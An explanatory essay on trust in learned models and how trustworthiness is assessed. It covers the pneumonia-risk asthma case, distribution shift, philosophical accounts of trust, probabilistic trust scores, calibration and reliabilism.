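# Trust in Learned Models and How Their Trustworthiness Is Assessed

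## Why a high test score does not settle whether to rely on a model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data. Nobody writes the rules it uses to turn an input into an output, so nobody can consult them to predict what it will do with a new input. Hospitals use learned models to estimate a patient's risk, banks use them to score loan applications, and the large language models behind chatbots are learned models too. People considering whether to rely on a model usually start by testing it on cases whose right answers they already know and measuring how well it does. Much of the literature on trust in learned models concerns what such a test does not establish, and what other evidence could establish it.

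### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which compute their output through layers of weighted sums, so no single weight can be read as a statement about patients. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and went forward with models such as logistic regression, an older statistical method that multiplies each item of information about the patient by a weight and adds up the results.

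They gave up some accuracy by doing so. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a gap of about 0.02 on another.

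The wide gap between the best network and logistic regression probably overstates how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), published a decade after the project began, reported eleven models fitted to 1,601 patients and tested on 686 others. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but logistic regression had scored 0.829 when fitted to only 800 patients, and the researchers suspected that their procedure for choosing variables was responsible. A system of readable rules scored 0.851, which did not differ significantly from the network's score.

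The narrow gap comes from a larger dataset of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models by the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. The eight rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

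The rule-learning system revealed the problem because anyone can read its rules and object to them. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives as an example the rule that a patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia.

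Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors on the project, who said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals treated an asthmatic with pneumonia as an urgent case and often sent the patient straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to watch their breathing, so they probably sought help sooner. Fast and aggressive care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The rule was therefore true of the patients in the data, but it was dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home, because patients labeled "low risk" would not have received the care that kept the death rate low.

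The team inferred that the neural network had learned this rule because they could read a different model fitted to the same patients. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule system had learned it, then "certainly" the networks had too, while the slides of Caruana (2017), *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, use the more careful "probably". Some retellings leave out the inference. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) incorrectly says that the researchers examined the network and discovered the asthma pattern inside it.

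The team could have dealt with the asthma pattern by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma entry from the records, or altering the recorded outcomes of asthmatics. They rejected the network because it might have learned other patterns of the same kind that no readable rule had happened to expose. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example: if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a negative weight on one item, which someone could set to zero or make positive.

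Later work gives the worry some support. For the 2015 paper, the researchers fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on the same 14,199 patients. The model is a sum of separate graphs, one for each item of information and ten more for pairs of items. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, intensive care explains these patterns too, but they leave this for further investigation. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the old network had also learned these patterns.

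Reading the model does not reveal the correct risk for asthmatics either. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing models of this type, flattens the asthma term so that asthmatics receive an average risk. It calls this edit conservative, since one might argue that their risk should be above average. Deciding how far above requires medical judgment, because the hospital records contain so little data on asthmatics who went without the extra care.

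### What the test measured

A model's *features* are the items of information it receives about each case, such as age, temperature or a history of asthma. *Training* means adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs fit the known outcomes. A model can fit its training cases closely just by reproducing chance patterns in them, so developers set aside part of the data, the *held-out test data*, and measure performance on that. The 1997 study used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

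This procedure has a sound basis, within limits. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) state the main conditions under which a test score reliably estimates performance in use: the test set is large enough, and the cases met in use follow the same probability distribution as the known data. The pneumonia test set was large, but its patients had been treated in the same hospitals under the same habits of care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk was right about those in the test set. Caruana (2022) points out that such predictions improve a model's test score. Correcting the asthma weight would, if anything, have lowered the score.

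*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data on which it is used. It often results from the passage of time or a move to another place. The 14,199 pneumonia patients were all adults who had left hospital in 1987 and 1988, so other patients might differ from them. Acting on the model's predictions would have caused a less obvious kind of shift by changing the link between asthma and death. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes the hospitals' treatment policy as a confounding factor in the data and warns that adding such factors to a model as features may not be enough to make it reliable.

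The researchers of the 1990s knew about the problem in general terms. Every patient in the larger collection had been in hospital, so using a model to choose between hospital and home required assuming that patients very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in 1997, and it could fail for patients such as asthmatics. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it directly, but the researchers rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They proposed instead giving the model to some clinicians but not others and comparing how their patients fared. They concluded that high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful aid but not sufficient.

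The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues included outpatients, but how the patients treated in hospital would have done at home was still unknown. At the threshold the researchers examined, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. The researchers estimated that using the network could save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. However, 132 of the network's 394 patients had received hospital treatment, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home. The researchers list this among their assumptions and call the analysis preliminary.

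A model can also go wrong by relying on a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the answer in the available data but has no proper bearing on the task and may fail elsewhere. For example, the pneumonia database recorded a zero for the blood urea nitrogen test, a measure related to kidney function, both when the result was normal and when nobody had ordered the test. The readable model of 2015 gave patients with a zero a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. To that extent, the zero reflects a doctor's impression, and the signal would disappear in a hospital that tests everybody. Asthma is not as clean an example, because it does bear on pneumonia and only the direction of the effect was wrong for the purpose. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) uses the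 term *conceptual soundness* for the extent to which a model uses features appropriate to its intended task.

Whether a model is appropriate depends on the task. Caruana observes that an insurance company forecasting deaths and costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, because asthmatics who receive the usual care do die less often. The same model, with the same test score, would endanger patients if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

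### Access and explanation

Caruana calls the neural network a "black-box model", meaning that people cannot understand how it makes predictions. "Black box" can also describe a person's access to a model. Someone has *black-box access* if they can only run the model on inputs and see the outputs, and *white-box access* if they can also inspect its internal computation. The pneumonia researchers had white-box access, since they had built their networks and could print out every weight, but this did not make the model understandable. In the 2005 study, each network had 15,104 weights, and the final prediction was an average over ten networks.

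A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. One such method is to change the input and see how the output changes, for example by switching the asthma entry in a patient's record from yes to no and running the network again. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes another, which is to fit a simple model to the complicated model's answers for cases close to the one in question. The result is often a *feature attribution*, a number for each part of the input that represents its influence on the output. A readable model is its own description, but a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. The explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes the model's computation.

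### Who has to decide

Several people must decide whether to use a model in conditions that the test data only partly represent. The same evidence will not be enough for all of them.

Developers, and the validators who check a model before an institution approves it, decide about the model as a whole, for everyone it will be applied to. In the pneumonia project, the researchers had this role. Developers and validators need the test score, but they also need to know how the data came about, including which patients had received which care, and they need a way to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. After approval, they need to monitor the model because conditions change. Huang and Grote place the burden of proving that a model is reliable on its developers and the authorities that use it.

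A professional who uses a model's outputs faces one case at a time. Ambrosino and colleagues imagined a physician, unsure whether a patient could go home, who would consult the model, ideally one simple enough to work through on paper. An average error rate is of limited help to this physician, who needs to know whether the patient belongs to a group the model gets wrong. The physician also has information the model lacks. Cooper and colleagues mention the patient's preferences and whether there is family at home to help. The savings estimate of 2005 assumed that clinicians would follow the predictions, though Cooper and colleagues conceded that clinicians might ignore some of them, "appropriately (or inappropriately)". A doctor who knew why asthmatics in the data survived would be right to overrule a "low risk" label, but a doctor who saw only the label and the model's good record might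 not overrule it.

The person affected by a decision can rarely check the model behind it. Huang and Grote argue that experts should produce the evidence of reliability, through validation, auditing and monitoring, and that the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. To contest a particular decision, however, a person needs information about their own case. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the output would have changed had some feature been different, might provide it. Suppose a hospital sent an asthmatic patient home, and she learned that the model would have rated her risk higher if she had not had asthma. She would have a reason to demand a second look, which an AUC of 0.86 would not give her. Huang and Grote are doubtful, though, about how often such explanations reveal the error behind a bad decision.

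The asthma rule was found by luck, because one of the methods being tested happened to produce rules that people could read. Finding such flaws without relying on luck requires understanding what it means to trust a model, and how that differs from expecting it to score well. It also requires knowing which properties of a model warrant that trust, and how evidence of them can reach the developer, the doctor or the patient in time to affect their decisions.

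## What trust in a model is and what makes it warranted

*Trust* is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a model because they believe it will do what they expect. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the model, its capacity to do what people trust it to do, and doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it. People's trust in a model often doesn't match its trustworthiness. A doctor impressed by an AUC of 0.86 might have trusted the pneumonia network even though it probably rated asthmatics as safe to send home. Another doctor might refuse advice from a model that is nearly always right.

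Reliance is weaker than trust. People rely on a stool to hold their weight without believing that it has any obligation to them. Some philosophers think that people can at most rely on a model.

### Trust, reliance and commitment

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Her paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about. Someone who cannot always watch over her stamp collection has to leave it with somebody else, presumably somebody she trusts. She then depends on that person's goodwill, because the person now has the power to harm her. Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because a person who trusts can be betrayed and not just disappointed. For example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he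 would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), explains the difference in terms of commitments instead of goodwill. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate. Kant had never undertaken to be punctual for his neighbours' sake, so on this view they could neither trust nor distrust him to be on time.

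Both accounts make it hard to see how anyone could trust a model, since a model has no goodwill and makes no commitments. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) uses this point to object to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should trust AI itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust, which all hold that the person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it does not. The "rational" account requires only these conditions and treats trust as a prediction. The "affective" account adds that the other party acts out of goodwill, and the "normative" account adds that it acts because it ought to. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the three shared conditions but argues that it cannot meet the additional ones, because it has no emotions and nobody can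 hold it responsible. He concludes that the rational account describes reliance, and that people can rely on AI but not trust it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* defends the same conclusion about systems in clinical practice that patients may have to depend on.

The argument depends on Ryan's view that the rational account is not an account of trust. Someone who uses "trust" to mean confident prediction under risk can accept everything he says about models and still talk about trusting them, so the dispute is partly about a word. Ryan also has a practical worry that does not depend on the word's definition. He thinks that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to attribute human qualities to machines and draws attention away from the companies that build and use them. If an asthmatic dies after a hospital sends her home on a model's advice, the hospital should not be able to excuse itself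 by saying that the model broke her trust.

### Two replies

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for keeping the word "trust". One is that people treat AI models as if they had intentions, so "reliance" misdescribes their attitude. This reason is weak, because Ryan can agree that people have this attitude and reply that it is based on a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues themselves say that a model has no real intent.

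Jacovi and colleagues' better reason is that trust in a model is always trust that it will keep to a *contract*, meaning some stated behaviour in stated conditions. They adapt the idea from Hawley's work on commitment, where the trusted party has the commitment. A model's contract is instead a description that people write, which the model may or may not fit. If the contract commits anyone, it commits the developer, and Jacovi and colleagues say they chose the term partly because it implies an obligation on the developer's side. This answers Ryan better than the appeal to how people feel about machines, because the model needs only the capacity to behave as described and the obligation stays with people.

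In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) agrees with Ryan that nobody should treat a model as a moral agent, but still thinks trust in models is worth analysing. He regards a model as a tool, a function that always returns the same output for the same input, provided that any random numbers it uses count as input. Researchers who study trust between people often divide it into beliefs about another person's ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. For models, Shen keeps only ability and predictability, which leaves something close to Baier's reliance.

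Moral trust matters again when somebody else is using the tool. Shen calls this human-AI-human trust and divides it into three relations: the user's trust in the model, the trust that the deployer (a person or company) has in the model, and the trust between the user and the deployer. He compares it to trust between nations with nuclear weapons. Each nation may be sure that the other's weapons work and still not trust the other with them. One relation can also fail without the others failing. In one of Shen's examples, a developer and a user agree that a product is accurate, but the user has seen different evidence and doubts that it is fair. The user would prefer the model to have less control over decisions but cannot arrange this, and so stops using the product.

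Shen's division fits Baier's view of betrayal, since a patient can feel betrayed by a hospital that knew about the asthma pattern and used the network anyway. The division also means that assessing a model cannot settle every question about trust, because a good model may belong to an untrustworthy organisation.

### From vulnerability to warrant

Jacovi and colleagues begin their definition of trust in a model with vulnerability. A person is vulnerable to a model if they think it might cause an event that they do not want. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model is vulnerable because a wrong score may lead to a loan that the borrower never repays. The applicant is vulnerable to the opposite error, being refused a loan they deserved. If nothing is at risk, the question of trust does not arise. An expert can therefore check whether a model is trustworthy without trusting it, as a teacher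 marks an exam without depending on the pupil's answers. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task also measures very little. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven language datasets used to study explanations and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and high enough stakes for trust to matter.

Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, expresses the link between trust and risk in a system of logic. One of its rules allows a step from "someone has verified that this program meets its specification" to "this program is trusted to meet it", but no rule allows the reverse step. Pezlar argues that if trust always gave people access to the verification, they would have certainty and would not need trust. Trust with good grounds can therefore still go wrong. The logic describes an idealised reasoner, since actual people do not automatically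 trust whatever someone has verified.

Trust in a model is meant to let a person anticipate what the model will do and plan around it without checking each output. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone can trust a model without being able to anticipate its behaviour, in which case the trust does not achieve its purpose.

The contract specifies what the person expects. Jacovi and colleagues define a model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they believe it is trustworthy and accept vulnerability to its actions. Contracts include the conditions of use, so the same model can be trustworthy for patients who resemble those in its training data and untrustworthy for others. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and just as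 sure that it would crash on long ones. The question of how much he trusted the program overall would have had no useful answer.

Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by imagining a change in the model's capacity to keep the contract and asking whether the person's trust would change too. If it would not, something else is causing the trust. Distrust is likewise warranted if the model's untrustworthiness causes it, and Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as valuable. For example, a doctor who knows that a model is unreliable about asthmatics can still make good use of it for other patients.

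Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or its behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues call it *intrinsic* when a person understands how the model actually reaches its outputs and finds that the process matches what they already believe about good reasoning for the task. They compare this to believing a doctor who cites respectable studies. Even when a model is simple, such as a small decision tree for an expert task, a layperson may be able to follow every branch without knowing whether the branches are sensible. The pneumonia team's doctors knew what to expect, so the asthma rule gave them a reason for intrinsic distrust. Because this approach relies on the person's prior beliefs, a bad model may match a doctor's mistaken idea of sound reasoning about pneumonia.

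*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour, as when people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's results after deployment, or its results on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues observe that this kind of trust is trust in the evaluation. The trust is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases to come and the test's measure corresponds to the contract. The pneumonia test set did not represent asthmatics treated at home, so the network's high score did not warrant trusting it with those patients.

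### Two hard cases for the test

Suppose a user trusts a good model because it has a polished interface. The user will get good results, but Jacovi and colleagues still call the trust unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if somebody made it worse and left the interface alone.

Good models and good interfaces tend to go together because companies with large budgets can pay for both. Jacovi and colleagues accept this correlation but do not think it warrants trusting a model because of its interface. If the model's quality changed while the budget stayed the same, the user's trust would not change. Someone who chose products by their interfaces might do better than chance but would have no protection against a well-funded bad model.

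Whether a person's trust would fall if a model were worse can depend on when the model became worse. Suppose a doctor trusts a model because an independent laboratory tested it last year. If someone secretly damaged the model this morning, the doctor's trust would not change, and neither would the trust of the user who admires the interface. But if the model had been worse when the laboratory tested it, the laboratory would have reported a worse result and the doctor would have trusted the model less. The user's trust would still be the same, because the model's quality doesn't affect how its interface looks. The comparison therefore has to allow time for evidence of the change to reach the person. Even then, a doctor who never looks at new evidence will go on trusting a model that has deteriorated.

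Jacovi and colleagues' definition also needs a small repair, because it calls trust warranted if it would change when the model's capacity changed, without saying in which direction. A user might trust a model more after it got worse, perhaps because it agreed with them more often. That should not count as warranted trust, so the definition should require trust to rise and fall with the model's trustworthiness.

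Jacovi and colleagues' other case is a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy gives no reason to trust it to be correct, but it can still be useful if its errors follow a known pattern. Suppose a credit-scoring model assesses 500 salaried applicants and 500 self-employed ones, and gets 450 of the salaried and 50 of the self-employed right. A loan officer who knows only that it gets 500 of the 1,000 right should ignore it, but one who also knows the pattern can use it for salaried applicants, where it is right nine times in ten, and disregard it for the others.

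The officer's trust is warranted if the officer learned the pattern from the model's actual behaviour. If the developer changed the model so that it began to misjudge salaried applicants, a new analysis would show this, and the officer would stop trusting the model's judgements of them. If the officer had merely guessed the pattern, the trust would be unwarranted even though the guess was right. If the officer had learned it from an explanation of the model, the trust would be warranted only if that explanation was accurate.

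This case shows that an average is a poor guide when errors cluster, and that two contracts for the same model ("right about applicants" and "right about salaried applicants") can get opposite verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues draw a more general lesson from it, that trusting a model to be correct is really trusting that the user can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This is too strong, because if a model made one error in ten thousand cases, with no pattern to the errors, a person could reasonably trust it to be right without being able to say when it would be wrong.

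### Trustworthiness as a probability

These definitions say what warranted trust is, but they do not tell a validator how much to trust a particular model. Shen's proposal is to estimate the probability that the model will keep its contract. Without its subscripts, his formula is:

P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the model, a function from inputs to outputs.
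- D is the distribution of cases that the contract covers.
- T is a set of tasks, each a computation that measures some property of the model's behaviour, such as its error rate or the difference in error rate between two groups.
- S is a function that looks at the results of those tasks on D and returns 1 if the model has succeeded on the contract and 0 if it has failed.
- B is the available evidence about the model's behaviour.
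- P is the probability that a person should assign to success, given B.

Shen calls the items in B "behaviour certificates". Each pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion drawn from it, and he suggests grading them by how well the conclusion follows, how relevant it is to the contract and how easy it is to understand. His example is early medical models whose developers tested them at one hospital and concluded that they would work at another. The test results were good evidence, but only for a narrower conclusion.

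To apply the formula to an example with invented numbers, suppose the contract for a pneumonia model is that fewer than 2% of the patients it would send home will die. D is then the patients who will arrive at the hospital, T computes the death rate among those the model would send home, and S returns 1 if that rate is below 2%. For simplicity, assume that the true rate is either 1%, which meets the contract, or 4%, which breaks it, and that a validator initially considers these equally likely. The validator tests the model on 100 patients it would send home, and one dies. The chance of exactly one death is about 0.37 if the true rate is 1% and about 0.07 if it is 4%. Because the validator began with equal probabilities, the probability that the model meets the contract is now 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.07), or about 0.84.

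The validator then learns that the asthmatics in the test received intensive care. The test patients therefore don't represent D, since under the model's advice those asthmatics would be at home. Suppose the validator thinks there is an even chance that asthmatics at home would die often enough to push the rate over 2%, whatever the result for the other patients. The contract now holds only if both groups do well enough, so its probability falls to 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42, even though the model and its test score haven't changed.

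Shen describes the two stages as estimation and inference. In estimation, the validator has enough cases from D to measure the model's performance directly, and more cases narrow the uncertainty. In inference, the validator lacks such cases and has to reason from other evidence, as with the asthmatics. Shen advises developers to use estimation wherever they can.

Shen's formula produces what he calls a trustworthiness score, which is the degree of confidence that a given body of evidence supports. He describes this probability as subjective, and two validators with different evidence can give the same model different scores without either being wrong. The score is closer to a measure of how much a person ought to trust the model, and does not measure trustworthiness as a property of the model.

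The formula also depends on someone having written the right contract. Because S returns only 0 or 1, a model with a death rate of 1.9% succeeds just as fully as one with a rate of 0.1%. A model could also satisfy a contract about the overall death rate while patients in a small enough group died unnecessarily. Shen acknowledges that some requirements, such as adherence to ethical principles, are difficult to express as computations, but he thinks people should keep trying. The pneumonia researchers first had to discover what to require, since nobody would have thought to write a clause about asthmatics until a readable rule drew attention to them.

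### Too much trust and too little

A person can trust a model more or less than the evidence supports. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential review of research on automated systems, John Lee and Katrina See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it will fail, and people who trust it too little reject help they could have used. The right aim for an unreliable model is to reduce trust in it, although developers often aim to increase trust.

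Shen's example of over-trust is the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. For under-trust he cites the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, whose captain left the computer's route and struck a reef. The second example is weak, because the captain left the route to pass close to an island and had no particular doubts about the computer.

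Lee and See also discuss *resolution*, how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a doctor believes that every diagnostic model is right 80% of the time. If half the models she uses are right 70% of the time and half 90%, her trust is correct on average but has no resolution. Her trust would also fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, because it wouldn't change if any one of the models got better or worse.

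*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 articles and found several definitions of appropriate trust. Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when a person's trust in a system, based on beliefs about how trustworthy it is, equals its actual trustworthiness. Trust can be appropriate in this sense without being warranted. For example, a visitor who moderately trusts an online shop because its website looks attractive would have appropriate trust if the shop happened to be moderately trustworthy.

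Other articles in the review define appropriate trust by behaviour, as following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time and gives no sign of which outputs are wrong, a doctor who believes it is right 95% of the time trusts it exactly as much as she should. Yet the behavioural definition counts her as over-trusting if she follows a wrong output. A study that uses this definition therefore partly measures how easy the model's errors are to spot, and does not always show whether people have a correct view of the model.

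### Requirement lists as catalogues of contracts

Governments and standards bodies have published lists of the properties a trustworthy AI system should have. The best known in Europe comes from the expert group that Ryan criticises, which set out seven requirements in 2019 and turned them into a self-assessment checklist in 2020. Jacovi and colleagues suggest reading each requirement as a source of contracts. The table gives examples of such contracts for a hospital that uses a pneumonia model. These examples do not come from the expert group.

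| EU requirement | A possible contract |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A doctor can overrule any recommendation to send a patient home. |
| Technical robustness and safety | At every hospital, fewer than 2% of the patients the model would send home die. |
| Privacy and data governance | Nobody can recover a patient's record from the model's outputs. |
| Transparency | Patients learn that a model rated their risk. |
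| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The model misses high-risk men and high-risk women equally often. |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | The hospital sends nobody home to a family that cannot care for them. |
| Accountability | A named official answers for wrong decisions, and outsiders can audit the records. |

Some of these contracts concern the model, and a validator could test them by running it. Others, such as those on accountability and oversight, bind the hospital, which could break them all even if the model met every requirement that applied to it. Ryan's worry is partly justified here, because a label like "trustworthy AI" covers promises that only people can keep.

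*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared the seven requirements with ten earlier reviews of ethical guidelines for AI and found the same themes recurring, including privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. The agreement is mostly on the names of the themes. Fairness becomes a contract only when someone decides which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference to allow. Jacovi and colleagues note that formal measures of fairness each capture a different aspect of it and that no solution satisfies them all. Two organisations could therefore accept the same requirement but choose incompatible contracts.

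The lists also include requirements that the available tests don't cover. Jacovi and colleagues matched the European requirements with the kinds of documentation and analysis then available to developers. They could not name either for fallback plans, which cover what happens when a system fails.

The American list comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, and warns that organisations will usually have to trade some characteristics off against others. A system that gives wrong answers cannot make up for it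 by protecting privacy well, which is a reason to be careful about adding up scores for the characteristics.

### Single trust scores

Several researchers have tried to summarise trustworthiness in one number. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, proposed NetTrustScore for neural networks that classify images. Such a network gives each answer with a confidence C between 0 and 1. Wong and colleagues assume that people lose trust in someone who is confident and wrong, or hesitant and right, so they score a correct answer C and a wrong answer 1 − C. An answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Two exponents can make the formula stricter, for example by penalising confident errors more heavily in medicine, but the researchers set both to 1. They average the scores for each kind of answer, such as "teapot" or "screen", and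 then average those results to get NetTrustScore.

They tested four well-known networks on 2,500 photographs:

| Network | Correct answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

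Ranking the four models by NetTrustScore gives the same order as ranking them by correct answers. ResNet-50 comes first even though it is the most confident of the four when wrong, which is one of the two faults the score is meant to detect. Its larger number of correct answers outweighs this fault. Wong and colleagues note that overconfidence narrows its lead over MobileNet-V2, but someone who saw only the final scores would not know that ResNet-50 was overconfident.

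NetTrustScore can reward overconfidence. Suppose a network is right about 70% of the photographs of one kind and cannot tell which ones it got wrong, and both of the score's exponents are set to 1. If the network reports a confidence of 0.7 each time, which is accurate, its average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports complete certainty each time, its average rises to 0.70. A developer could therefore raise such a network's NetTrustScore by making it overstate its confidence.

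NetTrustScore covers a single contract, roughly that the network's confidence is well placed. Papademas and colleagues want to score a whole system against all seven European requirements. They represent the system's components and the requirements as points in a network, with links showing which depend on which. They apply PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other important pages, and TrustRank, a variant designed to detect spam. TrustRank starts with a few "seed" pages that people have judged trustworthy and passes part of their score along the links, so pages far from any seed receive little.

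Papademas and colleagues hope this will make self-assessment less subjective, but people still have to choose the seeds and decide which components depend on which. The calculation works from these links, without running the system on any cases. It also divides every score by the total, so the scores always add up to one. They can show which component ranks above another, but they would stay the same if every component became twice as trustworthy.

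Benchmarks for language models measure a wider range of behaviour. An early one, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxic language, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to prompts written to mislead it, so a single ranking of the two models could not have conveyed both results. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it followed instructions more precisely.

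This problem can arise whenever scores are averaged. Suppose one model scores 95 out of 100 in seven areas and 30 in privacy, while another scores 85 in all eight. The first ranks higher, with an average of about 87 against 85, but a hospital that handles patient records should probably choose the second. An average lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but a model's good results on stereotypes do not help a patient whose record has leaked. Weights can reduce the problem, but the right weights depend on the use, and the publisher of a benchmark does not know who will use the model or for what.

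High scores on each contract can also make people overconfident that a model will keep all of them. If a model has a 95% chance of keeping each of eight contracts, and the chances are independent, it has about a 66% chance of keeping them all. Shen recommends assessing contracts separately, then considering the risks and consequences of each before deciding how much control to give the model. An organisation could follow this advice by setting a minimum score for each contract and rejecting a model that falls below any of them.

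Wong and colleagues recommend using their NetTrustScore as a quick first step to find promising networks, then examining each network's results for individual answers. When they did this for ResNet-50, the network with the highest score, they found that many of its "screen" answers were unreliable.

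## Reliability: what a record of good performance can justify

People rely on many things they don't understand because those things have worked before. A model's *reliability* is how often its outputs are right, or good enough, in the conditions where it is used. Some philosophers argue that reliability is enough to justify believing a model's outputs, even if nobody can follow its computation. Whether to trust a model then depends largely on what counts as evidence of reliability, and a test score is only part of that evidence.

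### Computational reliabilism

The position comes from *process reliabilism*, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed from the 1970s. On this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, whether or not she knows how eyesight works. Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine doesn't make another good one likely.

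Durán and Formanek (2018) applied the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called the result *computational reliabilism*. They argue that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though it runs through far more steps than any person could check. Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended the argument to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine a model that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can trace. If the model is reliable, they argue, hospital staff are justified in believing that its dose is right.

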